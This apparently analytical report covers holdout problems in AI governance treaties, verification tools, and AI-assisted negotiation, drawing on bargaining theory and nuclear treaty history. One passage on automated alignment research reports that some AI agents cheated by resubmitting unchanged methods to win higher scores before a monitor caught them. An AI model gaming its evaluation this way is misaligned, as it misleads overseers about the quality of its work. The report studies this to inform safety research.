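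But political will can change faster than hardware. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September and announced joint ones in November, amid technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The equipment needed to verify a training limit could take years to develop. If a serious accident made both governments willing to accept a limit within weeks, the lack of verification tools would then hold them back. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

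The two dates are also linked. Some apparent unwillingness may be the distrust that Baker and colleagues describe, which better tools could reduce. Trump told CBS News in November that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position". Reliable verification could ease that worry by showing whether China was holding back too. It would do much less to persuade a government that wants to keep its lead, because a limit that binds both sides equally makes it harder to stay ahead.

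## How much power does the last required party have?

If an agreement needs every relevant party, each of them has a veto. A government can use its veto to block a deal that would hurt it. It can also refuse to sign until it gets better terms, because the others get nothing without its signature. A party that does this is called a holdout. How much it can extract depends on when it signs, what the organiser has already paid the others, and how well it would do without a deal.

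### Dividing a surplus of 30

Suppose an organiser needs three parties' consent to create a surplus of 30. It approaches them one after another, pays each on signing, and can't recover the money if a later party refuses. At each step, the organiser and the party split equally whatever the organiser still stands to gain.

The calculation starts with the last party. By the time the organiser reaches it, the organiser cannot recover the earlier payments, so the whole 30 depends on this signature and the last party gets 15. The organiser can foresee this when it meets the second party, whose signature is therefore worth only 15 to it, and it pays 7.5. The first signature is worth 7.5, so the first party gets 3.75 and the organiser keeps the other 3.75.

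The last party gets four times as much as the first, although all three consents are equally necessary. With ten parties, the organiser would keep only about 0.03. Even with three parties, an organiser facing start-up costs of 5 would not begin, although the deal would create a net gain of 25.

In a simultaneous deal, signatures take effect and money changes hands only once everyone has signed. Nobody is last, and an equal split gives the organiser and the three parties 7.5 each. The organiser can get the same result in separate meetings by promising the first two parties 7.5 each, payable only once all three have signed. That leaves 15 for the organiser and the last party to split equally, so both get 7.5.

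Some parties would also gain by refusing. Suppose the last party could earn 10 by staying out, perhaps by racing ahead while the others hold back. It would then want that 10 plus half of the remaining 20, whereas in a simultaneous deal it would get the 10 plus only a quarter of the 20.

| | Paid one by one | Signed together | Paid one by one, last party earns 10 by refusing | Signed together, last party earns 10 by refusing |
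|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | 3.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| First party | 3.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Second party | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Last party | 15 | 7.5 | 20 | 15 |

If the organiser pays the parties one by one, approaching the difficult one first makes things worse. The other two would later take 22.5 between them, leaving only 7.5 for the difficult party, which wants at least 10, so the deal would fail.

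### Three reasons to refuse

A holdout would gain from the deal as offered but refuses because it wants more. Other parties refuse because the deal would make them worse off, and some because they don't trust the tool it depends on.

Offering a holdout more money encourages others to hold out. It is better to make refusal less profitable, either by having everyone sign at the same time or by designing the agreement so that it still works if any one party refuses.

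A party that would lose from the deal needs compensation, which works only if the others gain more than it loses. If a limit costs one state 8 and brings the others 30, any payment between those figures leaves everyone better off. If it costs that state 40, the others would lose by paying enough to compensate it. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) describes how, under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid developing countries' costs of complying to make joining attractive.

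A party that distrusts the agreement needs evidence. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a verification system that works honestly and lose 20 from one that leaks its secrets. It should join only if it thinks the chance of a leak is below one-third. If it thinks the chance is one-half, it expects to lose 5 by joining. A payment above 5 would persuade it to join, but so would a joint test that lowered its estimate to one-quarter, since joining would then be worth 2.5 to it without any payment.

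The organiser may struggle to tell a party with a sincere objection from one that is holding out for money. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, that bargainers try to seem less interested in a deal than they are. A holdout will therefore claim that the deal hurts it or that the inspectors are spies. The organiser can partly test such a complaint by offering exactly what would answer it. A state that fears leaks has reason to accept a supervised trial on dummy data, while a state that wants money will probably find another objection. The test can still mislead, because a state that really fears leaks may refuse the trial if it suspects the trial is rigged.

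### What a unanimity rule costs

Buchanan and Tullock ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. If any one member can act for everybody, the others must expect many decisions that harm them. They argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that only requiring everyone's consent removes this danger completely, because anyone who would lose can refuse or demand compensation.

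Buchanan and Tullock weigh this against the cost of bargaining. When two people negotiate, each knows that they may lose their own share by being stubborn. In a group of three, each is less responsible for a failure and less sure what the others will do, so each concedes less. Buchanan and Tullock expect the bargaining cost per person to rise with the number of consents required, probably at an increasing rate. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

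Suppose a group has ten members. Each member whose consent the rule does not require adds 10 to the group's expected loss from unwelcome decisions, and collecting k consents costs k² in bargaining. Requiring all ten consents therefore costs 100. Requiring five costs 50 in unwelcome decisions and 25 in bargaining, for a total of 75, which is the lowest possible.

Now suppose the group wants to ban something that would cause an expected loss of 500 unless all ten members comply, and it can't impose the ban on members who reject it. With nine consents, the group has spent 81 on bargaining and still faces the loss of 500, so it is worse off than with no consents. With ten, it avoids the loss, and its total cost is the 100 it spent on bargaining.

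Buchanan and Tullock's case for majority decisions therefore depends on the group's ability to bind the minority. Their example is a rule in some American towns that lets a fifth of the nearby property owners block an exception to the zoning plan. Getting four-fifths to consent is much easier than getting everyone to, because a stubborn owner who rejects an offer of compensation may not find enough others to join the protest. But objectors have to accept an exception once the town grants it, while a state that rejects a treaty isn't bound by it.

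Rae (1975) criticises the ideal of consensus, arguing that people can't avoid being vulnerable to others' authority and that a universal right of consent is impossible. One reason to doubt the ideal is that a veto protects whoever prefers things as they are. If a state vetoes a ban on a dangerous technology, its neighbours have to live with a risk they never consented to.

Agreement is also harder to reach between some parties than others. Buchanan and Tullock expect members of a sharply divided group to be stubborn, which makes near-unanimity very difficult, but also to insist on it because they fear what the others might do to them. The United States and China fit this description well.

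### Treaties that no one can enforce

No authority can make a state join a treaty the way a government can make citizens pay taxes they voted against. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asks which agreements can survive without such an authority. In one of his examples, five identical countries decide whether to help provide a public good. Each country that helps lowers its own payoff by 4 and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 3. Each country ends up with 11 if all five help and 0 if none does. No country helps on its own, because it would lose 4 and gain only 3.

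The treaty in this example attracts only two members. They get 2 each, and the three outsiders get 6 each. If one member left, the other would stop helping and the leaver would drop to 0, so both stay. A third country would get 5 by joining, less than the 6 it gets as an outsider. The five countries together get 22, compared with 55 if all took part.

The obvious remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until a set number of countries have ratified it. But the threat to abandon the treaty isn't credible, because governments can always renegotiate. If the clause requires all five countries, one that refuses should get 0, which gives it a reason to sign. If it refuses anyway, though, the other four can get 8 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. The refuser then gets 12, more than the 11 it would get as a member.

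The threat to stop helping if one country leaves becomes credible when cooperation is barely worthwhile. In another of Barrett's examples, helping costs a country 149, and each helper brings every country a gain of 1. If 150 countries all help, each comes out ahead by 1. If one leaves, the other 149 would only break even, so they lose nothing by stopping. In general, the number of countries that join the model's treaty is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of helping divided by the gain each helper brings to each country. Barrett concludes that a treaty can sustain cooperation among all the world's countries only when the total gain is small. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had already found that such agreements can do little to improve matters.

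This pessimism rests on free riding. In the five-country example, the country that refuses hopes the others will carry on without it. Under a strict unanimity rule, it can't free ride, because four members produce no benefit for anyone. The agreement collapses automatically if one party refuses, so the remaining problem is how much each party can demand for joining. A limit on AI training has both problems, because a rival that stays out gains from the others' restraint and can also undo it.

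In the experiments in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, players could vote on how many members an agreement needed. This worked very well when the best outcome required everyone. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked a profitable coalition, possibly because they disliked letting non-members ride free. States might likewise reject a worthwhile pact among seven of ten because the other three would benefit without contributing.

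Battaglini and Harstad's *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* is also less pessimistic than Barrett's work. In their model, countries that invest in green technology weaken their position in the next round of talks. Only a large coalition commits itself for long enough to avoid this, so countries have a reason to help make the coalition large.

Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum participation clauses require, which suggests that the clauses usually help countries coordinate and do little to deter free riding. He also notes that an agreement can get all states to join by asking very little of them, as the APEC leaders' unanimous declaration in Shenzhen did.

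### The test-ban treaty and its 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives each of 44 listed states a veto, because it enters into force only when all of them have ratified it. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), these are the states that had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them. The treaty had already faced a veto in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, and the talks there ended without unanimity on 9 August 1996. The UN General Assembly got round that veto by adopting the treaty by vote a month later, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts.

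Thirty years later, the treaty is not in force, although 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel as having signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea as having done neither. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

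Russia's stated reason was parity with the United States, Kommersant reports. In October 2025, President Trump said he intended to resume American tests to be on equal terms with Russia and China. He accused both of testing in secret, which they deny. Each government wanted to match what it believed its rival was doing, and neither was asking for a payment. Under a weakest-link rule, matching is every party's best reply.

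The nine states have kept the treaty from entering into force, but some of what it was meant to achieve has happened anyway. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty is not the only reason, because the largest nuclear powers have kept voluntary moratoriums since the 1990s. Its monitoring network, which detects explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles, is more than 90% complete. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory commission, told Kommersant that Russia hosts 32 of the 337 planned facilities and opened the last of its 32 after withdrawing its ratification. On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, so in November 2026 about 250 experts could only rehearse one in Namibia.

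The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons set a much lower bar, requiring only 50 ratifications from any states. The UN adopted it in 2017 and it entered into force in 2021, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). It now has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, but none of the nine nuclear powers has joined, and none planned to attend the review conference that opened on 30 November 2026, Kommersant reports. The treaty's scientific advisers found that nuclear-armed states had only enlarged their arsenals in recent years.

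If the test ban treaty had required ratification by any 50 states, it would have been in force long ago. Its parties could then inspect one another, but the treaty still wouldn't bind the United States, China or Russia.

### Getting round a veto

A threshold weakens holdouts by giving the organiser alternatives. In the example with a surplus of 30, suppose any two of the three parties would be enough. If the second party asks too much, the organiser can turn to the third and still keep 15. The organiser and the second party therefore split only the other 15, and the second party gets 7.5. By similar reasoning, the first also gets 7.5, so the organiser keeps 15 instead of 3.75. But the calculation assumes that two parties can create the whole 30. If the third can still cause the harm, a threshold brings the agreement into force sooner but doesn't protect anyone from that party.

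Under a weakest-link rule, everyone's safety depends on the effort of the least willing party, and side payments can win that party over. Barrett warns that they do little by themselves, because someone must then make sure the rich countries keep paying. They can also attract new claimants. The 1911 treaty on North Pacific fur seals, as outlined in Barrett's slides *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, banned hunting at sea, redistributed the catch among the parties and deterred newcomers. Without that deterrence, anyone with a boat could have started hunting to demand a share for stopping. An AI agreement that pays actors who could do harm also needs some way of limiting their number.

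Under provisional application, states carry out some or all of a treaty before it legally enters into force. The nuclear test ban's monitoring network, which already operates, is a similar arrangement. Provisional application suits measures that are useful or impose little burden without the last party, such as reporting incidents. It is dangerous for a training pause, because the last party would catch up while the early members paused.

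A conditional commitment is a promise to join if certain others do. Suppose two of five states would each join once one other state had, and the remaining three would join once two, three and four others had, respectively. If they all wait, none joins, because even the two most willing states need another to join first. If each instead lodges its promise with a neutral official, the official can see that every condition holds when all five join. The promises then take effect together, so no state has to go first or waste its effort.

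Such a scheme depends most on its most willing members. If the state that wanted four companions refused to join, the other four would still satisfy one another's conditions. But if one of the two most willing states refused, the most demanding state would drop out, then the next most demanding, until nobody was left.

Conditions based on numbers also ignore which state is missing. If the missing state can still cause a catastrophe, the others will be keeping to limits that don't protect them. They can avoid this by naming that state in their conditions, but that restores its veto. Signing together stops a party from gaining leverage by signing last, but it can't remove a veto that comes from the power to do harm.

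When a problem is split into separate agreements, a party that refuses to join can block less. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommends separate but linked agreements on individual greenhouse gases. Buchanan and Tullock expect less hard bargaining when parties trade in small steps, because less is at stake in each one. Governments can set up an AI incident hotline while they still disagree about a training limit. The danger is that they sign the easy agreements and leave out the most important one.

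### Who could hold out in an AI agreement?

The United States and China are the hardest parties to replace, because either could undo a training limit alone. Each distrusts the other. An inspection system that both trusted would remove that reason to refuse, but the United States would still have another, because it wants to keep its lead.

Even a willing American president may not be able to commit the country to a treaty. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block it. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it.

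Chip suppliers could hold out for better terms before joining a scheme that tracks every new chip. Competition among them reduces this power only if the organiser can choose between them. If the scheme needs one company to build tamper-proof sensors and three are able to, the organiser can turn down any that asks too much. If it needs every maker of high-bandwidth memory to report its sales, any of the three makers can leave a gap in the tracking by refusing, and a fourth maker would add another veto. ASML has no rival in the machines that print the finest circuits, so it would have a strong position under either kind of scheme.

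Governments can compel these companies by law, which shifts the veto from the companies to their governments. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and South Korea regulates two of the three memory makers. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is a harder case because Beijing does not recognise its government. An agreement might therefore depend on an authority that China, one of the main parties, would not allow to sign.

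AI developers are rarely required signatories, because a state can regulate its own companies without their consent, but any company can refuse to join a voluntary pledge. A developer's leverage comes mainly from what it can do without anyone's permission. A company with a dangerous model could demand a large payment for not publishing the weights, but it would lose that leverage as soon as it published them. If governments paid, other companies would have a reason to train similar models and demand the same.

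## Can the tools be built before everyone agrees to use them?

A party with a veto can keep an agreement from taking effect, but it can't stop others from building the tools the agreement would need. Building those tools can therefore require fewer participants than using them. One well-funded team may be enough to design a system for verifying a limit on AI training, but the limit holds only if every relevant party submits to the checks.

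Let dᵢ be party i's effort on development, and let aᵢ be 1 if it adopts the finished tool and 0 if it doesn't. If development is strictly best-shot and adoption strictly weakest-link, each party's benefit is

max(d₁, …, dₙ) × min(a₁, …, aₙ).

Suppose three states put 5, 0 and 0 units of effort into developing a tool. Each gets a benefit of 5 if all three adopt it and nothing if any one refuses, even if the first state doubles its effort. This calculation assumes that a state's willingness to adopt the tool doesn't depend on who built it. If states will use only tools they helped design, all of them must take part in development too.

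### One laboratory discovers, every developer applies

The same split between invention and adoption applies to safety methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States had paid for the invention, but it could make Soviet weapons safer only if the Soviet Union installed it.

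A new method of alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developers intend) would raise the same problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could discover such methods for ten failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents shared their findings and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

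For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and his co-authors asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising their own methods. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960 per failure, excluding the chips.

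The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% in an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That result took only about 2,400 training examples, though the early version had already received some alignment training.

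Chen and colleagues published their code, so other developers can copy the approach. They would still have to check for side effects and adapt the tests, which become too easy as models improve. At these prices, adoption will probably depend more on developers' willingness than on money.

If a method stops four of every five disasters, like the defence in the earlier ten-actor example, the overall yearly risk would be just under 10% if all ten developers applied it, 13% if one didn't, and 40% if none did. Partial adoption therefore achieves most of the benefit when developers are similar, unlike partial adoption of a training limit. But a single refusing developer with a 30% risk would keep the overall risk above one-third, and reckless developers are probably the most likely to refuse.

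Universal adoption would also spread any hidden flaw in the method to every developer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The August experiment avoided the worst of this risk by choosing failures that existing tests can measure. Even so, 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A monitor caught them, but the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

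Discovery was also not purely best-shot. On one failure, agents closed 23% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one when they could read one another's results, and 17% when they couldn't. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that smaller contributors also help.

### Why build before anyone signs?

The most obvious reason to start early is that the tools take time to build. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. If that effort starts only when governments agree, the agreement will go unverified for years. Forethought argues that even a small speed-up could matter if it brings a protective capability into use before the dangerous one it counters.

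*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. Scientists had proven the underlying technology in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, less than a year into the pandemic. The example shows that a working idea can take many years to become a product, and that early work on it can be valuable in an emergency.

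A government also has little reason to accept inspection by a device that nobody has tested. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects under way. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that taps the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats computations to check them. A start-up, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, and it reports no results yet that would settle whether the equipment is good enough for a treaty.

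Building the tools early can also lower the cost of joining an agreement, which matters a great deal when everyone must join. Suppose ten parties would each gain 10 from an agreement, and each has its own cost of joining, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. A party joins if its cost is below 10, so all ten join only 16% of the time. If ready-made tools cut every party's cost by a twelfth, all ten would join 39% of the time.

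Finally, builders can test their tools where mistakes do little harm. An arbitration tool can rule on old disputes whose outcomes are known, or work alongside a human arbitrator who makes the binding decision. A mediation tool can help colleagues agree on an office temperature. Success in these settings is weak evidence that a tool could cope with a state that is trying to deceive it, but failures are easy to find and fix.

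Companies will build some of these tools anyway, which weakens the case for charitable or public funding. 80,000 Hours replies that funders should look for gaps, such as forecasting on subjects that don't interest financial traders. Treaty verification is a clearer gap, because it has few customers until there is a treaty. Advocates disagree about how many people should do this work. 80,000 Hours would like a few hundred more people to work on AI tools for better decisions, while Forethought suggests that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on these and related tools.

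### Would a rival use a tool it didn't build?

Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, reports that a Chinese state media article accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Verification equipment designed in America would meet the same suspicion. If it were designed around Nvidia's hardware, it could also be of little use in a Chinese data centre. According to TechRadar, Treasury Secretary Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to develop their own.

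Publishing the code would reduce some of the distrust. The state in the earlier example would gain 10 from an honest verification system and lose 20 from one that leaks its secrets, so it joins only if it thinks the chance of a leak is below one-third. Suppose its initial estimate is 50%. Its experts search the code, with an 80% chance of finding any backdoor hidden there, and find nothing. If a backdoor could only be in the code, the state's estimate falls to 17% and it joins. If a backdoor is equally likely to be in the chips, where reading the code can't reveal it, the estimate falls only to 38% and the state stays out.

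Designing a verification tool together lets each side's engineers learn how the hardware works. Bucknall and colleagues expect joint development to make the parties trust the tool more and use it more readily. It could also make the tool compatible with each side's equipment. But the parties may have to reveal sensitive details of their chips, and either could plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. Devices that sit outside the chips reduce the need for disclosure. Open development with large rewards for finding flaws makes planting a backdoor riskier but doesn't rule it out.

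The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, offers a model of limited trust. Aircraft carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own. It can therefore check what the visitors are able to see without having to trust their intentions.

To address the question of who controls the machines, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, verified by both sides, that could run checks on confidential data without revealing the data to either. Neither government would have to send its secrets to a rival's computers. The data centre couldn't find chips that a state has hidden elsewhere, and somebody would still have to manufacture the chips it runs on. It would also gather valuable secrets in one place, making it a target for spies.

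Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. The joint paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, with government and industry involved.

Some tools avoid the problem because each country can run its own copy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens, among the most valuable things the United States and China could share. China could adapt an American test and run it on its own models without admitting an American inspector. Private testing would improve safety, but it would not let Washington verify that China had acted on the results.

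### Cartels, coups and faster AI

A price-fixing cartel also has a verification problem, because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others, who can't see its books. A confidential auditor that could prove every member had kept its prices up would make the cartel more stable, and coup plotters could use one to check one another's loyalty. Forethought adds that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats.

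80,000 Hours replies that malicious actors are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation, which these tools would reduce. Their rarity is only partly reassuring, because one malicious group may be enough to carry out a coup. 80,000 Hours also recommends giving many people access to the tools, so that no group gains a dangerous advantage. This could help citizens keep up with a better-informed government, but it would not help customers who don't know that a cartel exists.

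Builders can reduce the risk of misuse by making tools narrow. A cartel can do little with a device that reports only whether a training run exceeded a limit, but a great deal with a general-purpose auditor. Open code makes misuse harder to prevent, because publishing the code to reassure a rival government also lets a cartel copy the tool.

Safety work can also speed up dangerous AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models both safer and more useful. 80,000 Hours argues that small projects add little to the billions that companies already spend on AI. That argument is weaker for a specific discovery than for general excitement about AI, because every developer can use a discovery once someone publishes it. A developer could, for example, give automated researchers capability tests instead of safety tests. Chen and colleagues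 expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Measuring how much computing power a training run used is much less likely to speed up dangerous AI.

Partial safety can even increase the danger. The company in the earlier example would earn 10 from a release and bear 2% of a loss of 1,000. If the chance of disaster is 60%, the company expects to lose 12 and holds the system back. If a new method lowers the chance to 40%, it expects to lose only 8 and goes ahead, which exposes the world to an expected loss of 400. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this range of partial safety the dangerous valley and recommends licensing rules that would let a regulator block such a release.

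Tools can also become outdated before anyone uses them. Forethought acknowledges that AI progress will make some current work obsolete, and that waiting may be cheaper. Suppose a tool costs 100 to build now, or 20 in two years, when AI systems can do most of the work. Suppose also that having it during those two years would be worth 1,000 to governments ready to use it. Building now costs 80 more, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that governments will be ready is above 8%. Tests, published standards and trained inspectors should keep their value longer than a device made for one generation of chips.

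### Does early building speed adoption?

The Cold War precedents are encouraging but inconclusive. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with widening the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually enabling the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Bucknall and colleagues say that the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods, helped advance arms control agreements. But governments tend to invest in verification when they already hope for a deal, so we can't conclude from the order of events that the tools caused the agreements.

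The nuclear test ban treaty is less encouraging, because its nearly complete monitoring network has not led the last nine states to join. Nobody knows, though, whether fewer states would have ratified without the network.

There is even less evidence from AI. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Their request shows that developers want the tools before there is an agreement, but governments would have to adopt them. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September have no verification mechanism.

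Stronger evidence would be a case in which a government refused an agreement because it couldn't check compliance, then accepted similar terms after its own engineers tested a prototype. Researchers could also take governments that were equally keen at the start and compare how long their agreements take to come into operation when the equipment already exists and when it doesn't.

A cheaper experiment would test the tools on companies. A funder could take pairs of companies that are already negotiating, offer a finished confidential-monitoring tool to a random half of the pairs, and measure how many reach a deal and how quickly. Companies can rely on courts if a deal goes wrong, so a good result would be better evidence about contracts than about treaties. If the tool made no difference even between companies, there would be much less reason to expect it to win over rival states.

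## What does AI-assisted negotiation gain two parties at a time?

Two governments, or two companies, can make a deal without anybody else's consent. Five parties form ten pairs, so they can make ten such deals. If one party refuses to deal with anyone, the other four can still make six deals, but a scheme that needs all five would fail.

In a group of n parties, one party that refuses to cooperate removes 2/n of the possible two-party deals, which is 40% among five parties but only 10% among twenty. The table assumes that each of five parties is willing to cooperate with the same probability, independently of the others.

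| Chance that each party is willing | Average share of the ten deals that go ahead | Chance that a scheme needing all five goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% |

A scheme that needs everyone may still be the better choice if it is worth enough more than the two-party deals. If each party is 90% likely to be willing, the scheme must be worth 1.4 times as much as all ten deals together to match their expected value. If each is 50% likely, it must be worth eight times as much.

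Deals also differ in value. Suppose two of the five parties are three times as large as the others, and each deal is worth the product of the two parties' sizes. The ten deals are worth 30 in total. A small party that refuses to take part lowers the total by 8, and a large one lowers it by 18. If the two large parties were the United States and China, either could remove more than half of the value by staying out.

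### Cheaper search and bigger packages

Parties miss many deals because finding and negotiating them costs too much. Suppose the gain from a deal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and both parties know its rough size beforehand. If negotiating costs 40, they pursue only deals worth more than that, and the average pair gains 18 after costs. If AI systems cut the cost to 10, the average pair gains 40.5. Lower search costs matter most in large groups, which have more pairs than diplomats could look into. The 193 members of the United Nations, for example, form 18,528 pairs.

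AI systems could also bargain over many issues at once. Suppose one state would gain 5 from seeing a second state's reports on AI incidents, and the second would lose 2 by sharing them. The second would gain 5 from the first's test for dangerous biological capabilities, and the first would lose 2 by sharing it. Neither will give its information away, but if they swap, each gains 3. Negotiators call this logrolling. The trade is easy to find with two issues, but 20 yes-or-no issues allow more than a million packages. A computer can check them all, provided it has both sides' preferences.

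Each side has a reason to hide the worst price it would accept. A buyer who admits that he would pay 60 invites the seller to ask for 60. A mediator who hears both sides in confidence removes that risk, but the parties can still lie to the mediator.

### Why good deals fail

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem applies when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and neither can be sure that a mutually beneficial deal exists. They showed that no procedure can meet all of these conditions at once:

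- A trade happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Each party does best by telling the truth, given that the other does.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

The second condition is less restrictive than it looks, because any procedure in which people exaggerate has an equivalent in which they tell the truth.

Suppose a seller's cost of giving up a machine and a buyer's value for it are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both send sealed offers to a mediator. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between. A buyer who values the machine at 60 and faces a seller who offers her true cost expects to gain 9 by offering 60. Offering 40 raises his expected gain to 12. He loses the deals in which the seller's cost is between 40 and 60, but he pays less in all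 the others.

The seller is tempted to exaggerate too. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus 8.3, and the seller asks for two-thirds of her cost plus 25. If his value is 60 and her cost is 40, he offers 48.3 and she asks for 51.7, so they don't trade, even though trading would produce a gain of 20. They trade only when his value exceeds her cost by at least 25. On average they capture 84% of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure without outside money can do better in this case.

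A rich mediator could remove both parties' reason to lie by charging the buyer the seller's cost and paying the seller the buyer's value, since neither party's report would then affect its own price. But on every trade the mediator would lose an amount equal to the whole gain, which is 20 in this example.

Verifiable disclosure changes the result because the theorem assumes that the mediator can rely only on what the parties say. Suppose an AI mediator could inspect the seller's accounts and the buyer's plans, set a price and then delete the data. It would find the buyer's value of 60 and the seller's cost of 40 and propose a price of 50. Every worthwhile trade would happen, and the pair's average gain would rise from 14.1 to 16.7.

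Some parties would still prefer secrecy. A buyer who values the machine at 60 expects to gain 9 with full disclosure and an equal split, compared with 6.1 from sealed offers. A buyer who values it at 100 expects 25 from disclosure but 28.1 from sealed offers, because he can hide how keen he is. But refusing to disclose might reveal that he is keen, since only keen buyers have a reason to refuse.

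Disclosure also works better for some facts than others. Accounts can show what a machine cost, and logs can show how much computing a company used, but no record shows exactly how much a government fears falling behind its rival. That fear may matter most in talks about limiting AI.

Even honest parties can fail to agree if their standards for an acceptable deal differ, for example if one wants the largest total gain and the other the most equal split. Center on Long-Term Risk points out that choosing between these principles favours one side, so the parties may end up bargaining over the principle. They may also start with different beliefs, so that one thinks a threat is credible and the other thinks it is a bluff. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to one. The Center suggests that AI developers settle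 such questions early, while they can't yet tell whom a rule would favour.

### What happened when AI agents negotiated

The largest test so far was an online tournament in February 2025. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiating agents. Over the whole competition, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each role-play. They haggled over the price of a chair and negotiated a rental contract and a job offer. The contract and the job offer each covered several issues, which left room for logrolling, where each side concedes on issues it cares less about to gain on those it cares more about.

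The researchers had another AI model rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned slightly fewer points than cold agents in the negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached an impasse more often. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics.

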